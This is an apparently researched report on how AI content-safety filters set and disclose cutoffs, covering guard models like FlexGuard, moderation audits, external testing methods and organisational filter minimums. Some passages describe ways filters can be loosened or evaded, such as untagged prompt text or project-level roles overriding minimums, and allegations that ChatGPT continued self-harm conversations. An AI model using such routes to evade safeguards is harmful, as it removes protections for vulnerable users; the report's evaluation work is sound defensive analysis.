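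OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it said the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times and that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). Both sides could be right about the numbers, since a chatbot can recommend help and still continue a dangerous conversation.

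Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the family also alleges OpenAI relaxed ChatGPT's safeguards on self-harm in the months before the death. The claim concerns how OpenAI told the model to behave in conversations about self-harm, not the cutoff of a separate filter.

The case was one of many against OpenAI. The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* counted 33 coordinated lawsuits against the company on December 1, 2026. Whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible was still unsettled, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*.

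The family says OpenAI's role would have stayed hidden if they had not searched Raine's devices. If so, the public learned of this miss only through that search, even though OpenAI's own system had scored it hundreds of times.

### Do operators loosen quietly?

Critics of AI companies and platforms often suspect them of loosening their filters quietly. These four cases support that suspicion only in part:

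| Case | How the public found out | Did the operator loosen a cutoff? |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's removal of posts | Zuckerberg announced it | Yes |
| YouTube's limit for public-interest videos | Journalists saw training material | Yes |
| Meta's 95% rule for advertisers | Journalists saw internal documents | Unknown, because Reuters reported no earlier cutoff |
| OpenAI's self-harm scores | A family sued | The family alleges a failure to act on scores, not a change of cutoff |

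Only YouTube's change is a documented case of an operator loosening a cutoff without telling the public. Meta prominently announced its change to post removals, probably because many politicians and users wanted less moderation. It said much less about the size of the change, and its first-quarter report confirms that the thresholds rose but doesn't give the old or new values.

We can't tell from these cases how common quiet loosening is, because they include only changes that someone announced, leaked or uncovered in court. A company that deploys an AI filter could very easily loosen it quietly. It can move its cutoff from medium to high by changing one setting in a private account, and its users see only that the chatbot refuses a little less often.

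## Would a finer or continuous score give better control?

With four grades, a deployer can move the cutoff only by a whole grade. A filter that returned a score from 0 to 100 would allow smaller adjustments. How useful those adjustments are depends on what the score measures and how the deployer picks the cutoff.

### How many cutoffs are enough?

The deployer in the earlier two-curve model is willing to block 2 percent of harmless requests. The table shows how much harm that deployer's filter catches if the vendor spaces its boundaries evenly between 0.5 and 2.5.

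| Available cutoffs | Distance between them | Best cutoff within the 2% limit | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 31% |
| 9 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 40% |
| 21 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 46% |
| Any score | None | 2.05 | 48% |

Going from three cutoffs to five doesn't help this deployer, because the new cutoff at 2.0 would block 2.3 percent of harmless requests. With 21 cutoffs, the filter does almost as well as with a continuous score. This assumes the filter ranks messages equally well however finely it reports the score, which real filters often don't.

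### A test with three levels of strictness

The researchers behind *FlexGuard* built a test set, FlexBench, to see how filters cope when the policy changes. It has 2,000 prompts and 2,000 replies, each in one of five severity tiers, and three policies that draw the line in different places:

| Policy | Tiers that count as harmful | Harmful share of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | Low, moderate, high, extreme | 50% |
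| Moderate | Moderate, high, extreme | 37.5% |
| Loose | High, extreme | 25% |

A language model proposed a category and a tier for each item, and human annotators checked and corrected these labels in two rounds. A senior annotator settled disagreements. This process raised each annotator's pace from about 25 items an hour to 90. The model's labels matched the human ones on 69.9 percent of prompts and 63.2 percent of replies.

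The paper gives the same two percentages for a separate check, in which people labelled 1,000 training items from scratch, so it may have reported one measurement twice. Which check produced the figures matters because people who see a suggested answer first tend to accept it. Either way, the model and the humans disagreed on about a third of the items.

### How FlexGuard learns its score

FlexGuard's training data came with only "safe" and "unsafe" labels. The team therefore had a language model score each item from 0 to 100 using written rules, and then adjusted that raw score r′ to fit the original label:

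r = 0.4 × r′ if the label is "safe"

r = 40 + 0.6 × r′ if the label is "unsafe"

A raw score of 70 becomes 28 for a "safe" item and 82 for an "unsafe" one. The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out its reasoning, a harm category and a score. The model learned first from examples, then from rewards for naming the right category and scoring close to the target. If the target is 80, a score of 80 earns 2 points, a score of 60 earns 1 and a score of 0 loses 2.

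For prompts, the rules start from one of five base values (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and then add or subtract a few points, so the result is less continuous than it looks. An item that starts at 50 can gain 8 points for how concentrated the risk is, 3 for a major risk factor and 3 if the risky theme fills at least half the text, for a total of 64. That is above the preset loose cutoff of 60, so small bonuses can move an item past a cutoff just as a higher base value would. The adjustment also puts every "unsafe" training item at 40 or above and every "safe" one at 40 or below. The preset moderate cutoff of 40 therefore largely reproduces the team's original yes-or-no labels.

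### Results on FlexBench

The researchers compared FlexGuard with filters that give a yes-or-no verdict and with two that output a few severity levels. The first, from *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), has one safe level and four harmful ones. The second, from *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024), has three harmful levels. For each policy, the researchers tuned these filters' cutoffs on a separate set of labelled examples. GPT-5 had no cutoff, so they gave it the policy in words.

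| Filter | Prompts, strict | Prompts, moderate | Prompts, loose | Replies, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexGuard, tuned cutoffs | 84.0 | 83.1 | 78.3 | 80.3 |
| FlexGuard, preset cutoffs | 80.6 | 83.6 | 76.6 | 78.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 83.0 | 75.2 | 67.1 | 76.6 |
| BingoGuard | 81.8 | 72.5 | 68.3 | 76.6 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 76.9 |
| GPT-5 | 71.0 | 77.6 | 71.3 | 77.4 |

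Qwen3Guard's F1 score on prompts falls from 83.0 under the strict policy to 67.1 under the loose one, a relative drop of 19.2 percent. The test itself probably causes much of this drop, which *FlexGuard* treats as evidence that yes-or-no filters are brittle. A filter with 80 percent recall and a 15 percent false-positive rate under every policy would have an F1 of 82 on the strict test and 71 on the loose one, because fewer items count as harmful under the loose policy. The FlexGuard model started at about the same F1 as Qwen3Guard and fell by only 7 percent, so the mix of items is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two models' drops.

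On replies, FlexGuard's lead is much smaller. The paper's text reports a lead of 9.64 percent over GPT-5, but the averages in its table are 80.29 for FlexGuard and 77.43 for GPT-5, a lead of 3.7 percent. With preset cutoffs, FlexGuard is only about two points ahead of the two filters with a few levels.

FlexGuard also had an advantage on that test, because its training scores and the test's labels follow severity rules from the same team. On public tests with ordinary yes-or-no labels, it averaged 84.0 on prompts, level with Qwen3Guard's loose mode and slightly below BingoGuard's 84.4. On replies, it beat both by about a point. A finer score seems to help most when the policy changes, the situation the team designed it for.

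### When tuning blocks everything

Some of the tuned competitors have suspicious scores. If a share h of the items is harmful, a filter that blocks everything has perfect recall and a precision of h, so

F1 = 2h / (1 + h)

That is 66.67 under the strict policy and 54.55 under the moderate one. Four results match these values exactly:

| Filter and test | F1 before tuning | F1 after tuning | F1 from blocking everything |
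|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts, strict | 48.28 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| Llama Guard 3, replies, strict | 59.35 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| WildGuard, replies, strict | 66.67 | 66.67 | 66.67 |
| WildGuard, replies, moderate | 77.54 | 54.55 | 54.55 |

Blocking everything would have raised Llama Guard 3's F1, so the tuning probably raised F1 as the team intended and produced a useless filter. This is a known weakness of F1. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that if a classifier gives every item the same score, the cutoff with the best expected F1 flags every item.

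WildGuard's moderate result needs another explanation. Its original verdicts scored 77.54, so a search for the highest F1 should have kept them. The tuning examples may have been unrepresentative, but a gap of 23 points suggests a mistake in reading the scores or applying the cutoff. Under the strict policy, WildGuard's score may match the score for flagging everything by coincidence, since its untuned verdicts also scored 66.67 there and can't have flagged everything.

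These errors make competing filters look weaker than they are. Qwen3Guard in its loose mode, with no tuning, averaged 77.8 on replies, less than a point below FlexGuard with preset cutoffs.

Choosing a cutoff by F1 also fixes how bad a miss is taken to be relative to a wrong block, without anyone deciding it. For calibrated probabilities, the cutoff that maximises F1 is half the best F1 the filter can reach, so it can never exceed 50 percent. If the best F1 is 80 percent, the cutoff is 40 percent, which under the cost rule treats a miss as 1.5 times as bad as a wrong block. If the best F1 is only 20 percent, the cutoff is 10 percent and a miss counts as nine times as bad. This ratio shifts with the quality of the filter or the share of harmful traffic, even when the harm itself is the same. A deployer with a 0–100 score would do better to work out the cutoff from a limit on false positives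 or an estimate of how bad each kind of mistake is.

### The number needs severity behind it

The FlexGuard team also trained simpler versions of the filter to test which parts of their method mattered. For one version, they replaced each "safe" label with a random score centred on 20 and each "unsafe" label with one centred on 80. This filter produced a continuous score but had learned nothing about how severe the harm was.

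| Training method | Prompts, average F1 | Prompts, worst policy | Replies, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no labels | 64.3 | 59.5 | 64.6 |
| Random scores based on those labels | 64.6 | 51.9 | 58.5 |
| Severity scores, adjusted to fit the labels | 77.9 | 72.3 | 77.7 |
| Full FlexGuard | 81.8 | 78.3 | 80.3 |

The random scores did no better than plain labels on average and did clearly worse in the worst case. Nearly all the improvement came from training the filter on severity. A filter trained well on five severity levels might achieve much of the same improvement, but the team didn't train one on the same data.

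In the same experiments, the paper reports an average F1 of 66.96 on prompts for severity scores without the adjustment, but a worst case of 73.14. This is impossible, because an average can't be lower than the lowest number in it. The average may be a misprint for 76.96, which would fit the neighbouring results. Until the team corrects the error, readers can't tell how much adjusting the labels helped on prompts.

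### Likelihood is a poor guide to severity

Many filters already compute a fine-grained number, the probability they assign to the word "unsafe". A deployer might hope to use it as a severity scale, so that raising the cutoff releases the mildest content first. Yin and colleagues tested this with 988 replies whose severity levels people had checked. The levels depend partly on how actionable the content is. For a question about building a bomb, a general outline ranks below detailed steps, which rank below a guide with links to materials.

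Llama Guard 3 and BingoGuard assigned harmful replies an average "unsafe" probability above 90 percent at every severity level. Among 279 questions with several replies, Llama Guard 3's probabilities ranked the replies' severity in the wrong order for 56, and BingoGuard's did so for 80. Raising the cutoff on such a filter would therefore sometimes release a worse reply while still blocking a milder one.

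BingoGuard's separate severity output works better:

| Severity level | Harmful replies flagged as unsafe | F1 for naming the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (mildest) | 19.3% | 73.0 |
| 2 | 75.2% | 78.5 |
| 3 | 95.2% | 81.5 |
| 4 | 96.7% | 80.9 |

BingoGuard's yes-or-no flag misses four fifths of level 1 replies because the team left them out of the flag's training data. Including them lowered its scores on other tests, which often treat such replies as safe. A strict deployer would have to use the severity levels instead of the flag.

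A filter can also be good at detecting harm but mediocre at grading its severity. Ji and colleagues trained a filter that caught 94 percent of unsafe exchanges. They define severe harm as widespread, lasting damage that would take national or international resources to repair. The filter graded only 64 percent of severe exchanges as severe, so a deployer who blocked only that grade would let the other 36 percent through. It graded minor harm correctly 47 percent of the time.

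### A hundred numbers, two of them in use

A score can range from 0 to 100 and still offer almost no choice of cutoff. The reasoning filter mentioned earlier is an extreme case, with 99.8 percent of its scores at zero or one. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* examined only that one reasoning filter, but *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency in several models and traced how it arises.

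Each model was tested with and without written reasoning before the verdict. In one example, a model first gave a harmless message a 9 percent chance of being unsafe, but the figure rose to 99 percent as the model reasoned. Confidence rose in the same way across many false alarms, so the mistakes ended up with the same near-certain scores as the correct verdicts, and no cutoff could separate them.

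Reasoning improved the overall accuracy of a safety filter built on Llama 3. But with false positives held to 1 percent, recall was 40.0 percent without reasoning and 13.8 percent with it. A deployer who compared the two versions on accuracy alone would pick the one that misses much more harmful content at that limit.

Asking a model to write down its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 made things worse. Chegini and colleagues tried this with a reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on nine sets of safety data:

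| Source of the score | Recall at 1% false positives, no reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the verdict word | 30.6% | 16.8% |
| Confidence written as a number | 10.0% | 15.5% |

On several of the nine sets, the written scores caught nothing within the limit. Tied scores can explain this. Suppose the highest score a model gives is 95, and it gives that score to 400 of 1,000 harmful messages and 30 of 1,000 harmless ones. Blocking at 95 catches 40 percent of the harmful messages with a false positive rate of 3 percent, while blocking at 96 catches nothing. No cutoff gives a false positive rate of 1 percent, even though the scale has 101 values.

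FlexGuard also reasons before writing its score as a number. It may avoid the problem because its team trained it to score severity, whereas QwQ-32B only had instructions. But the FlexGuard team measured F1, not recall at a low false-positive rate, so whether it avoids the problem is untested.

Two methods partly remedy this. Telling QwQ-32B to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 90 percent certain raised its recall on ToxicChat from 21.5 to 40.1 percent, with the false positive rate still at 1 percent. In a related task, spotting answers that a source document doesn't support, averaging the scores from the two modes matched or beat the better one.

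### Dozens of cutoffs to set

Finer control also gives the deployer more to decide. *PGuard* describes a filter with 29 harm categories, each with its own cutoff for prompts and another for replies. The developers tuned these on labelled examples, and the results vary enormously. Here are the cybersecurity categories for one version:

| Category | Cutoff for prompts | Cutoff for replies |
|---|---|---|
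| Breaking into accounts or gaining privileges | 87% | 41% |
| Malicious code | 62% | 65% |
| Hacking attacks | 25% | 30% |
| Damage to network hardware | 62% | 43% |
| Phishing | 10% | 29% |

A deployer who set a single 50 percent cutoff for everything would be far stricter than the developers intended on prompts about accounts and far looser on phishing. Across all versions, the cutoffs range from 10 to 99 percent. Many are exactly 10, especially for prompts with images, which suggests that the search didn't go below 10 and that the best value may be lower.

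Text alone requires 58 cutoffs. Microsoft suggests starting with 50 labelled examples per category. With that many for each cutoff, a deployer would need 2,900. Few companies will collect that many, so most would probably keep the developers' cutoffs, which would then matter as much as a vendor's grade boundaries do now.

OpenGuardrails, a free filter, goes further and lets the deployer change the categories and the cutoff with every request. In *OpenGuardrails*, Wang and Li (2025) give the examples of a bank that looks for leaked data and a writing platform that turns off the political filter. They argue that Qwen3Guard can't offer such fine control because it returns labels in words. However, the FlexGuard team extracted a probability from Qwen3Guard and tuned that.

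Even with a continuous score, the paper uses three named settings: low (0.3), medium (0.5) and high (0.7). It describes high sensitivity as acting on weaker signs of harm, which requires a low cutoff, but the filter blocks least at the "high" setting of 0.7. A continuous score therefore doesn't prevent the confusion caused by vendors using "High" in opposite ways.

### The case for a few grades

An advantage of using only a few grades is that people can define each one in words and check it against examples, whereas nobody can write a separate definition for a score like 47 on a finer scale. A deployer, an annotator and a complaining customer can all read the same written definition of "moderate".

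People struggle to agree even on a few levels. When at least three annotators graded each of 200 BingoGuard test replies on its five levels, their agreement was 0.53 on a scale called Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

They therefore achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. A measure that penalises larger differences between levels more heavily gave 0.67, so many of the disagreements were probably between neighbouring levels. With labels this noisy, the difference between scores of 61 and 63 may mean nothing. A score halfway between two levels can still be informative if it reflects that people would split between them.

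*Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) makes a separate economic argument, showing that a certifier can sometimes tell the public more with coarse grades than with exact scores, because more companies apply. Suppose product quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and getting certified costs a company 0.4 on the same scale. If the certifier publishes exact scores, only companies with a quality above 0.8 apply, because the others gain too little to cover the cost. If it publishes only "pass" for everything above 0.5, a company with a quality of 0.55 also applies, since buyers will assume it is average among those that passed. Switching from exact scores to "pass" reduces the public's average squared error in judging quality from 0.043 to 0.021.

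This argument depends on companies being free to decline grading. Harbaugh and Rasmusen found that only 5 of 174 voluntary environmental labels gave exact scores or more than a few levels, while all 5 mandatory ones did. People who send a message to a chatbot can't decline to have the filter grade it, so the argument doesn't justify vendors hiding the underlying score. In *Can Information Imprecision Be Valuable?*, Biswas, Koufopoulos and Thakor find that coarse credit ratings can also benefit society, even though the agencies in their model make ratings coarse to maximise their own revenue.

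The strongest argument against coarse grades is that a filter combining two of them can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Engineers often grade a hazard's likelihood and severity separately, then look up the overall risk in a grid called a risk matrix. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) uses an example from Cox to show that a risk matrix can make this error.

Google Cloud's default rule, which blocks a reply if either its probability grade or its severity grade reaches the cutoff, can make the same mistake. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1, "high" begins at 0.67, and the deployer blocks only "high":

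| Reply | Probability of harm | Severity | Probability × severity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.42 | Allowed |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.07 | Blocked |

Reply A carries six times the expected harm of reply B, but the filter allows A and blocks B. A deployer could instead block replies based on the product of the two scores. That works only if the severity score measures an amount of harm, so that 0.6 is six times as bad as 0.1. FlexGuard's score is still ordinal, though it has more steps, because it starts from five evenly spaced base values that nobody derived from the size of the harm.

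A filter can return both a grade for people to discuss and a score for the deployer to set a cutoff on, as Google's sample outputs already do. Deployers can convert scores into grades themselves, but they can't work out the exact score from a grade.

### Who benefits from the finer choice?

A continuous score lets the deployer get closer to the cutoff it wants, which may not be the best one for everyone else. The table uses the earlier example, where a miss does 100 times as much harm as a wrong block, to show the cutoffs two deployers would choose and the total harm to society per 1,000 requests.

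| Deployer's share of the harm from misses | Best of three settings | Recall | Cost to society | Best of all scores | Recall | Cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.5 | 31% | 698 | 2.15 | 44% | 574 |
| 20% | 1.5 | 69% | 375 | 1.80 | 58% | 456 |

The deployer that bears 10 percent of the harm becomes stricter when it can choose any score, because "high only" was looser than it needed. The deployer that bears 20 percent becomes looser. It stayed at "medium and above" when it had three settings, but a continuous score lets it move part of the way to "high only", and about 1,100 more harmful requests pass in every million.

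## How can real strictness be measured, disclosed and kept in place?

Outsiders usually can't see a deployer's cutoff, but they can send the product enough messages with known labels and record how it handles each one. From the results they can estimate the filter's recall and false-positive rate, which together are its real strictness.

### A test that anyone can repeat

1. Collect harmful messages and have several people label each one with a category and a severity tier, without seeing how the filter grades it.
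2. Write harmless look-alikes for each category, such as a question about which cleaning products to keep apart. If possible, add ordinary messages from the product's own users.
3. Keep the whole set private.
4. Send every message through the finished product, at the settings its customers actually get.
5. Record whether the filter blocked something, the model refused, or the user got an answer.
6. Calculate recall for each severity tier, and separate false-positive rates for look-alikes and ordinary messages. Give a confidence interval for each.
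7. Repeat the test with the same messages after every update to the model or the filter.

Keeping a test private matters because vendors can train on any test they can download, even by accident. Goehausen and Sousa (2026) write in *GATE AI*, an evaluation of their own attack detector, that well-known public sets of attacks are almost certainly in the training data of any detector built on a modern language model. Even a private test reaches the vendor's servers when it is run. A tester could therefore use half the messages only occasionally. If the filter did much better on the other half, it would probably have been trained on those messages.

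The test has to go through the finished product because other software can change what the filter does. Microsoft warns that an application's design can affect filtering and tells customers to do their own testing. Kong's *AI Azure Content Safety Policy* describes a gateway that can apply Microsoft's filter, with its own cutoffs, to a single model or group of consumers, so two customers of the same product could get different levels of strictness. MuleSoft's *A2A v1 Azure Content Guardrails Policy* describes a similar gateway with a "fail-open" option, which presumably lets a message through unchecked if the call to Microsoft's filter fails. With the option off, the user gets an error instead.

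Outside testers should ask the deployer for permission if they can. Hundreds of harmful messages from one account look like abuse, and a vendor such as OpenAI may block the account's access to its models.

### How many messages does it take?

Suppose a tester sends 200 harmful messages and the filter blocks 138. Recall is 138 / 200, or 69 percent, but another 200 messages of the same kind would give a slightly different figure. If p is the measured share and n the number of messages, a standard 95 percent interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

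(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96. For 138 out of 200, it runs from 62 to 75 percent.

The overall figure can hide a lot. Here is one way the 138 blocks could be spread over three severity tiers:

| Severity | Messages | Blocked | Recall | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 40 | 50% | 39–61% |
| Moderate | 70 | 52 | 74% | 63–83% |
| Severe | 50 | 46 | 92% | 81–97% |
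| All | 200 | 138 | 69% | 62–75% |

If an update made the filter miss ten severe messages instead of four, overall recall would fall only from 69 to 66 percent, while recall on severe messages would fall from 92 to 80 percent.

Detecting a change takes more messages than most people expect. Suppose recall really falls from 69 to 59 percent, and the tester wants an 80 percent chance of noticing, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed. If the tester uses new messages each time, each run needs about

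n = 7.84 × (0.69 × 0.31 + 0.59 × 0.41) / 0.10² ≈ 360

where 7.84 comes from the chosen 80 and 5 percent. With 200 new messages per run, the chance of noticing the fall is only about 55 percent.

Reusing the same messages helps because a message that gets the same result both times adds no noise to the comparison. If a is the share of messages that newly pass and b is the share newly blocked, the tester needs about

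n = 7.84 × (a + b) / (a − b)²

If 12 percent newly pass and 2 percent are newly blocked, 110 messages are enough. If the update changes more results, with 20 percent newly passing and 10 percent newly blocked, the tester needs about 235. The tester needs this many for each tier or category they want to track separately, so a set that covers three tiers may need 700 harmful messages.

False-positive rates are usually low, so measuring them precisely takes larger samples. If the filter blocks 67 of 1,000 harmless messages, the confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from 5.3 to 8.4 percent. If it blocks none of 50, the true rate could still be almost 6 percent.

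Sending the same message five times shows how much the result varies, but 200 messages sent five times each are still a sample of 200, not 1,000. The tester should average the five results for each message and count that message once.

### Did the filter block it, or did the model refuse?

A developer with direct access to the model can usually tell whether a filter blocked a request or the model refused it. On Azure, a filter block returns either an error or a reply marked "content_filter" as the reason it ended, while a refusal by the model arrives as an ordinary reply. MuleSoft's gateway returns error code 403 when the filter blocks a message, and Google has separate codes for its adjustable filter and for content it always prohibits.

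Users of a finished chatbot see only what the deployer chooses to display. If the deployer turns every error into "Sorry, I can't help with that", a filter block can look exactly like the model's refusal. Identical wording every time suggests a fixed message from the deployer, since refusals written by a model tend to vary. If a reply disappears halfway through, a filter probably stopped it. But neither clue is proof, because a model can learn a stock refusal and a deployer can have another model write the block messages. If the product shows the same text in both cases, an outsider can't tell them apart without the deployer's logs.

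A parent who wants to know whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice needs only the combined result of the filter and the model's own refusals. Someone who wants to know what a change of cutoff did needs to measure the filter separately, because extra refusals by the model can make up for a drop in what the filter blocks. Suppose the filter's recall falls from 69 to 50 percent, and the model refuses 80 percent of whatever gets past it. The share of harmful messages that get an answer then rises from 6 to 10 percent. An outsider who measured only the combined result would need a large test to notice that increase, and it could disappear if a new model refused 88 percent.

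When the filter blocks a prompt, the model never receives it, so even the deployer can't tell from its logs whether the model would have refused. To find out, the deployer has to run the same prompts again with the filter set to report but not block. Microsoft and Google restrict that setting to some customers, while Amazon offers it to all.

### What have outside audits found?

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is one of the largest outside audits of commercial moderation services. The researchers sent more than five million queries to five services, using four sets of text that people had labelled as hateful or harmless. The Microsoft and Amazon services they tested were separate from the graded filters in Azure and Bedrock.

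The table shows results for two of the sets. Civil Comments contains long comments with mostly open hate. ToxiGen contains implicit hate and is partly machine-written.

| Service | Recall, open hate | False positives | Recall, implicit hate | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 92% | 7.5% | 48% | 7.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 98% | 58.4% | 65% | 39.1% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 72% | 20.4% | 36% | 16.4% |
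| OpenAI Moderation | 74% | 17.1% | about 46% | 5.6% |
| Perspective API | 79% | 3.3% | 25% | 1.2% |

The paper lists OpenAI's miss rate for implicit hate as 33.2 percent, but that doesn't fit the 70.3 percent accuracy in the same row. With equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, that accuracy and the false-positive rate imply a miss rate of about 54 percent, which is the figure used here.

Every service caught far less implicit hate than open hate. Google's service caught the most of both, but it did so by flagging a lot of harmless text. Of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless, it flagged 385.

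The audit also shows how much a poorly placed cutoff can reduce accuracy. On ToxiGen, Perspective's accuracy was only 61.6 percent, yet it scored a random hateful text above a random harmless one 83 percent of the time. In the two-curve model, a filter that ranks texts this well would reach about 75 percent accuracy with the best cutoff. Perspective's cutoff, which was too loose for implicit hate, therefore probably caused much of its inaccuracy. Hartmann and colleagues also suspect that cutoffs caused some of the errors, and they found that only Perspective's documentation included much guidance for deployers on choosing one. Google told customers in its documentation not to depend on its scores "for reliability or accuracy".

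To find out why the services made mistakes, the researchers replaced words for majority groups with words for minorities and left the rest of each sentence unchanged. Swapping in "gay" raised the hate score by 0.24 on average. With that increase, a harmless sentence that scored 0.3 would cross a cutoff of 0.5. No single cutoff can fix this, because one loose enough to allow these sentences also lets through more hate about everyone else.

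Two members of the team also read about 2,000 of the apparent mistakes. They judged that 7 to 12 percent of the supposed misses, depending on the service, weren't hateful. Anyone who runs a test like this should reread the apparent mistakes before publishing, since some will be errors in the labels.

The team ran the main experiments in spring 2024 and again that summer, with consistent results. But consistency over a few months doesn't rule out later drift, and few outsiders have the money or time to keep checking. Most of the services charge for queries, and Perspective allowed only one per second, so one part of the analysis took two weeks of continuous requests.

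### How to report a cutoff honestly

A recall figure means little without the false-positive rate at the same cutoff. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says its safeguards help block "up to 88%" of harmful content, which suggests that 88% is the best case. To use that figure, a deployer would need to know the filter strength, the test material and how much harmless content the same setting blocked.

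Honest reporting requires using the same cutoff for every dataset and choosing it on data that isn't used in the final score. Qwen3Guard's published average didn't meet this standard because it used the better mode for each test set.

Gate AI looks for attempts to take over an AI model, for example through instructions hidden in an email. Goehausen and Sousa evaluated it on 12,111 messages from 16 public datasets, and about 73 percent of the messages were attacks. They used the same cutoff for every dataset and report results at two cutoffs. The last column shows what precision would be if 1 percent of messages were attacks.

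| Cutoff chosen for | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1% false positives | 95.4% | 1.0% | 99.6% | 49% |
| Highest F1 | 98.9% | 4.2% | 98.5% | 19% |

Using one cutoff across datasets reveals weak spots that tuning it for each dataset would hide. Gate AI's F1 was 99.7 percent on one dataset but 74.6 percent on another built around role-play. Retuning the cutoff for the role-play set would have raised F1 there to 83.6 percent, but with a 7.9 percent false-positive rate.

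The paper is less clear about whether the developers chose the cutoff on separate data. It says in one place that they searched for the cutoff among the same predictions they then scored, and in another that they picked it from validation data without seeing the messages it was scored on. This probably matters little, because a single number fitted to 12,111 messages can't overfit much. But the 1.0 percent false-positive rate is based on only about 33 wrong blocks, so the true rate for such messages could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.4 percent.

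A bigger reason for caution is that the developers trained the detector on other messages from the same datasets. When they left out each dataset in turn and tested the detector on it, the detector did much worse than average on the role-play set. They add that the version they sell has had further training, so its results may differ.

Rival products are hard to compare with Gate AI because their vendors publish false-positive rates less often than any other figure. Lakera advertises a rate of 0.1 to 0.2 percent, but according to Goehausen and Sousa, this rate comes from an internal test with the filter tuned to each customer.

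Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, did choose their main cutoff on the test data, but they said so and checked how much difference it made. Their filter reviews each action that an AI agent proposes, such as deleting a file, and decides whether to let it go ahead, ask the user or refuse. The cutoff controls how readily the filter asks:

| Cutoff | Chosen on | Asked when it should have acted | Acted when it should have asked |
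|---|---|---|---|
| 0.68 | The test data | 5.05% | 4.96% |
| 0.65 | Separate data | 4.63% | 5.12% |

The two errors add up to about 10 percent with either cutoff, so choosing the cutoff on the test data gave Safety Sentry no real advantage. The same comparison on an email service that the filter had never seen is harder to trust. The rate of needless questions is 16.49 percent with the first cutoff and 13.95 percent with the second, but no single number of safe actions among the 198 in the email test can produce both percentages. The two rows must be based on different labels or different items.

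Chen and colleagues also found that the best cutoff depends on the product. The cutoff with the lowest total error was 0.78 for a password manager, 0.50 for a database and 0.38 for a ticketing system. A vendor should still report one cutoff across all its test sets, but a deployer with several products may have good reason to use more than one. If it does, it should publish results for each product.

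### Who can lift a minimum setting?

Measurement can show that somebody has loosened a filter. Google, Amazon and Microsoft also let an organisation set minimum filtering levels for its own teams, which can make filters harder to loosen.

Google's Model Armor rejects any new or edited filter configuration that is looser than the minimum that applies to it. Google Cloud's *Configure floor settings* explains that an administrator needs a special role to set this minimum for a whole organisation, a folder of projects or a single project. The setting closest to the project takes precedence, so someone with the role for a project can replace or disable the organisation's minimum. The minimum therefore holds only if the organisation withholds that role from people who might want to loosen the filter. Existing configurations are not checked, so a looser one may stay in place until somebody edits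 it.

Amazon's version is much harder to get around. According to AWS's *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), administrators of the organisation's main account choose a filter configuration that applies to every use of a Bedrock model in the accounts below it. Users of those accounts can see the configuration but can't change it. If a team adds its own filter, both apply and the stricter control takes precedence.

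Developers can still avoid some checks, because they can tag which parts of a prompt are checked and could leave harmful text untagged. AWS tells administrators to set the tag option to "ignore" to prevent this, but the sample policy in the same guide sets it to "honor", so an administrator who copies the sample still allows it. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management*, which announced the full release in April 2026, adds that administrators can exclude particular models from the rule.

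Azure's minimum is the weakest of the three. An owner or policy contributor for a subscription or resource group can create and edit rules and exempt particular deployments. But Microsoft's published ready-made rules for content filtering offer only two effects, "Audit" and "Disabled". Some of its other ready-made rules also offer "Deny", which blocks a setting that breaks the rule. An audit rule only marks the deployment as a violation, and the looser filter keeps running until somebody fixes it.

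| | Google Model Armor | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft Azure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the minimum | Holders of a special administrator role | Administrators of the main account | Owners and policy contributors |
| Can a team get below it? | Yes, with the role for its own project | Not by changing its own filter | Yes, but the deployment shows a violation |
| Who can see it | People with access inside the organisation | The main account and the accounts below it | Most users inside the organisation |

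None of the guides describes a way for customers, researchers or the public to see the minimum or learn that somebody has removed it. Because the people who set the minimum can also remove it, these tools protect a company from its own careless teams but don't protect the public from a company whose management wants a looser filter. Azure's approval rule is different, since Microsoft decides who may turn a filter off.

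The filter's developer can also limit what the deployer's cutoff can change. Safety Sentry's cutoff moves actions between "go ahead" and "ask", but if "refuse" is the filter's most likely verdict, the action stays blocked at every cutoff. However, the filter failed to refuse about 7 percent of the actions it should have refused, and for those a looser cutoff can still change the verdict from "ask" to "go ahead".

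### What must companies disclose?

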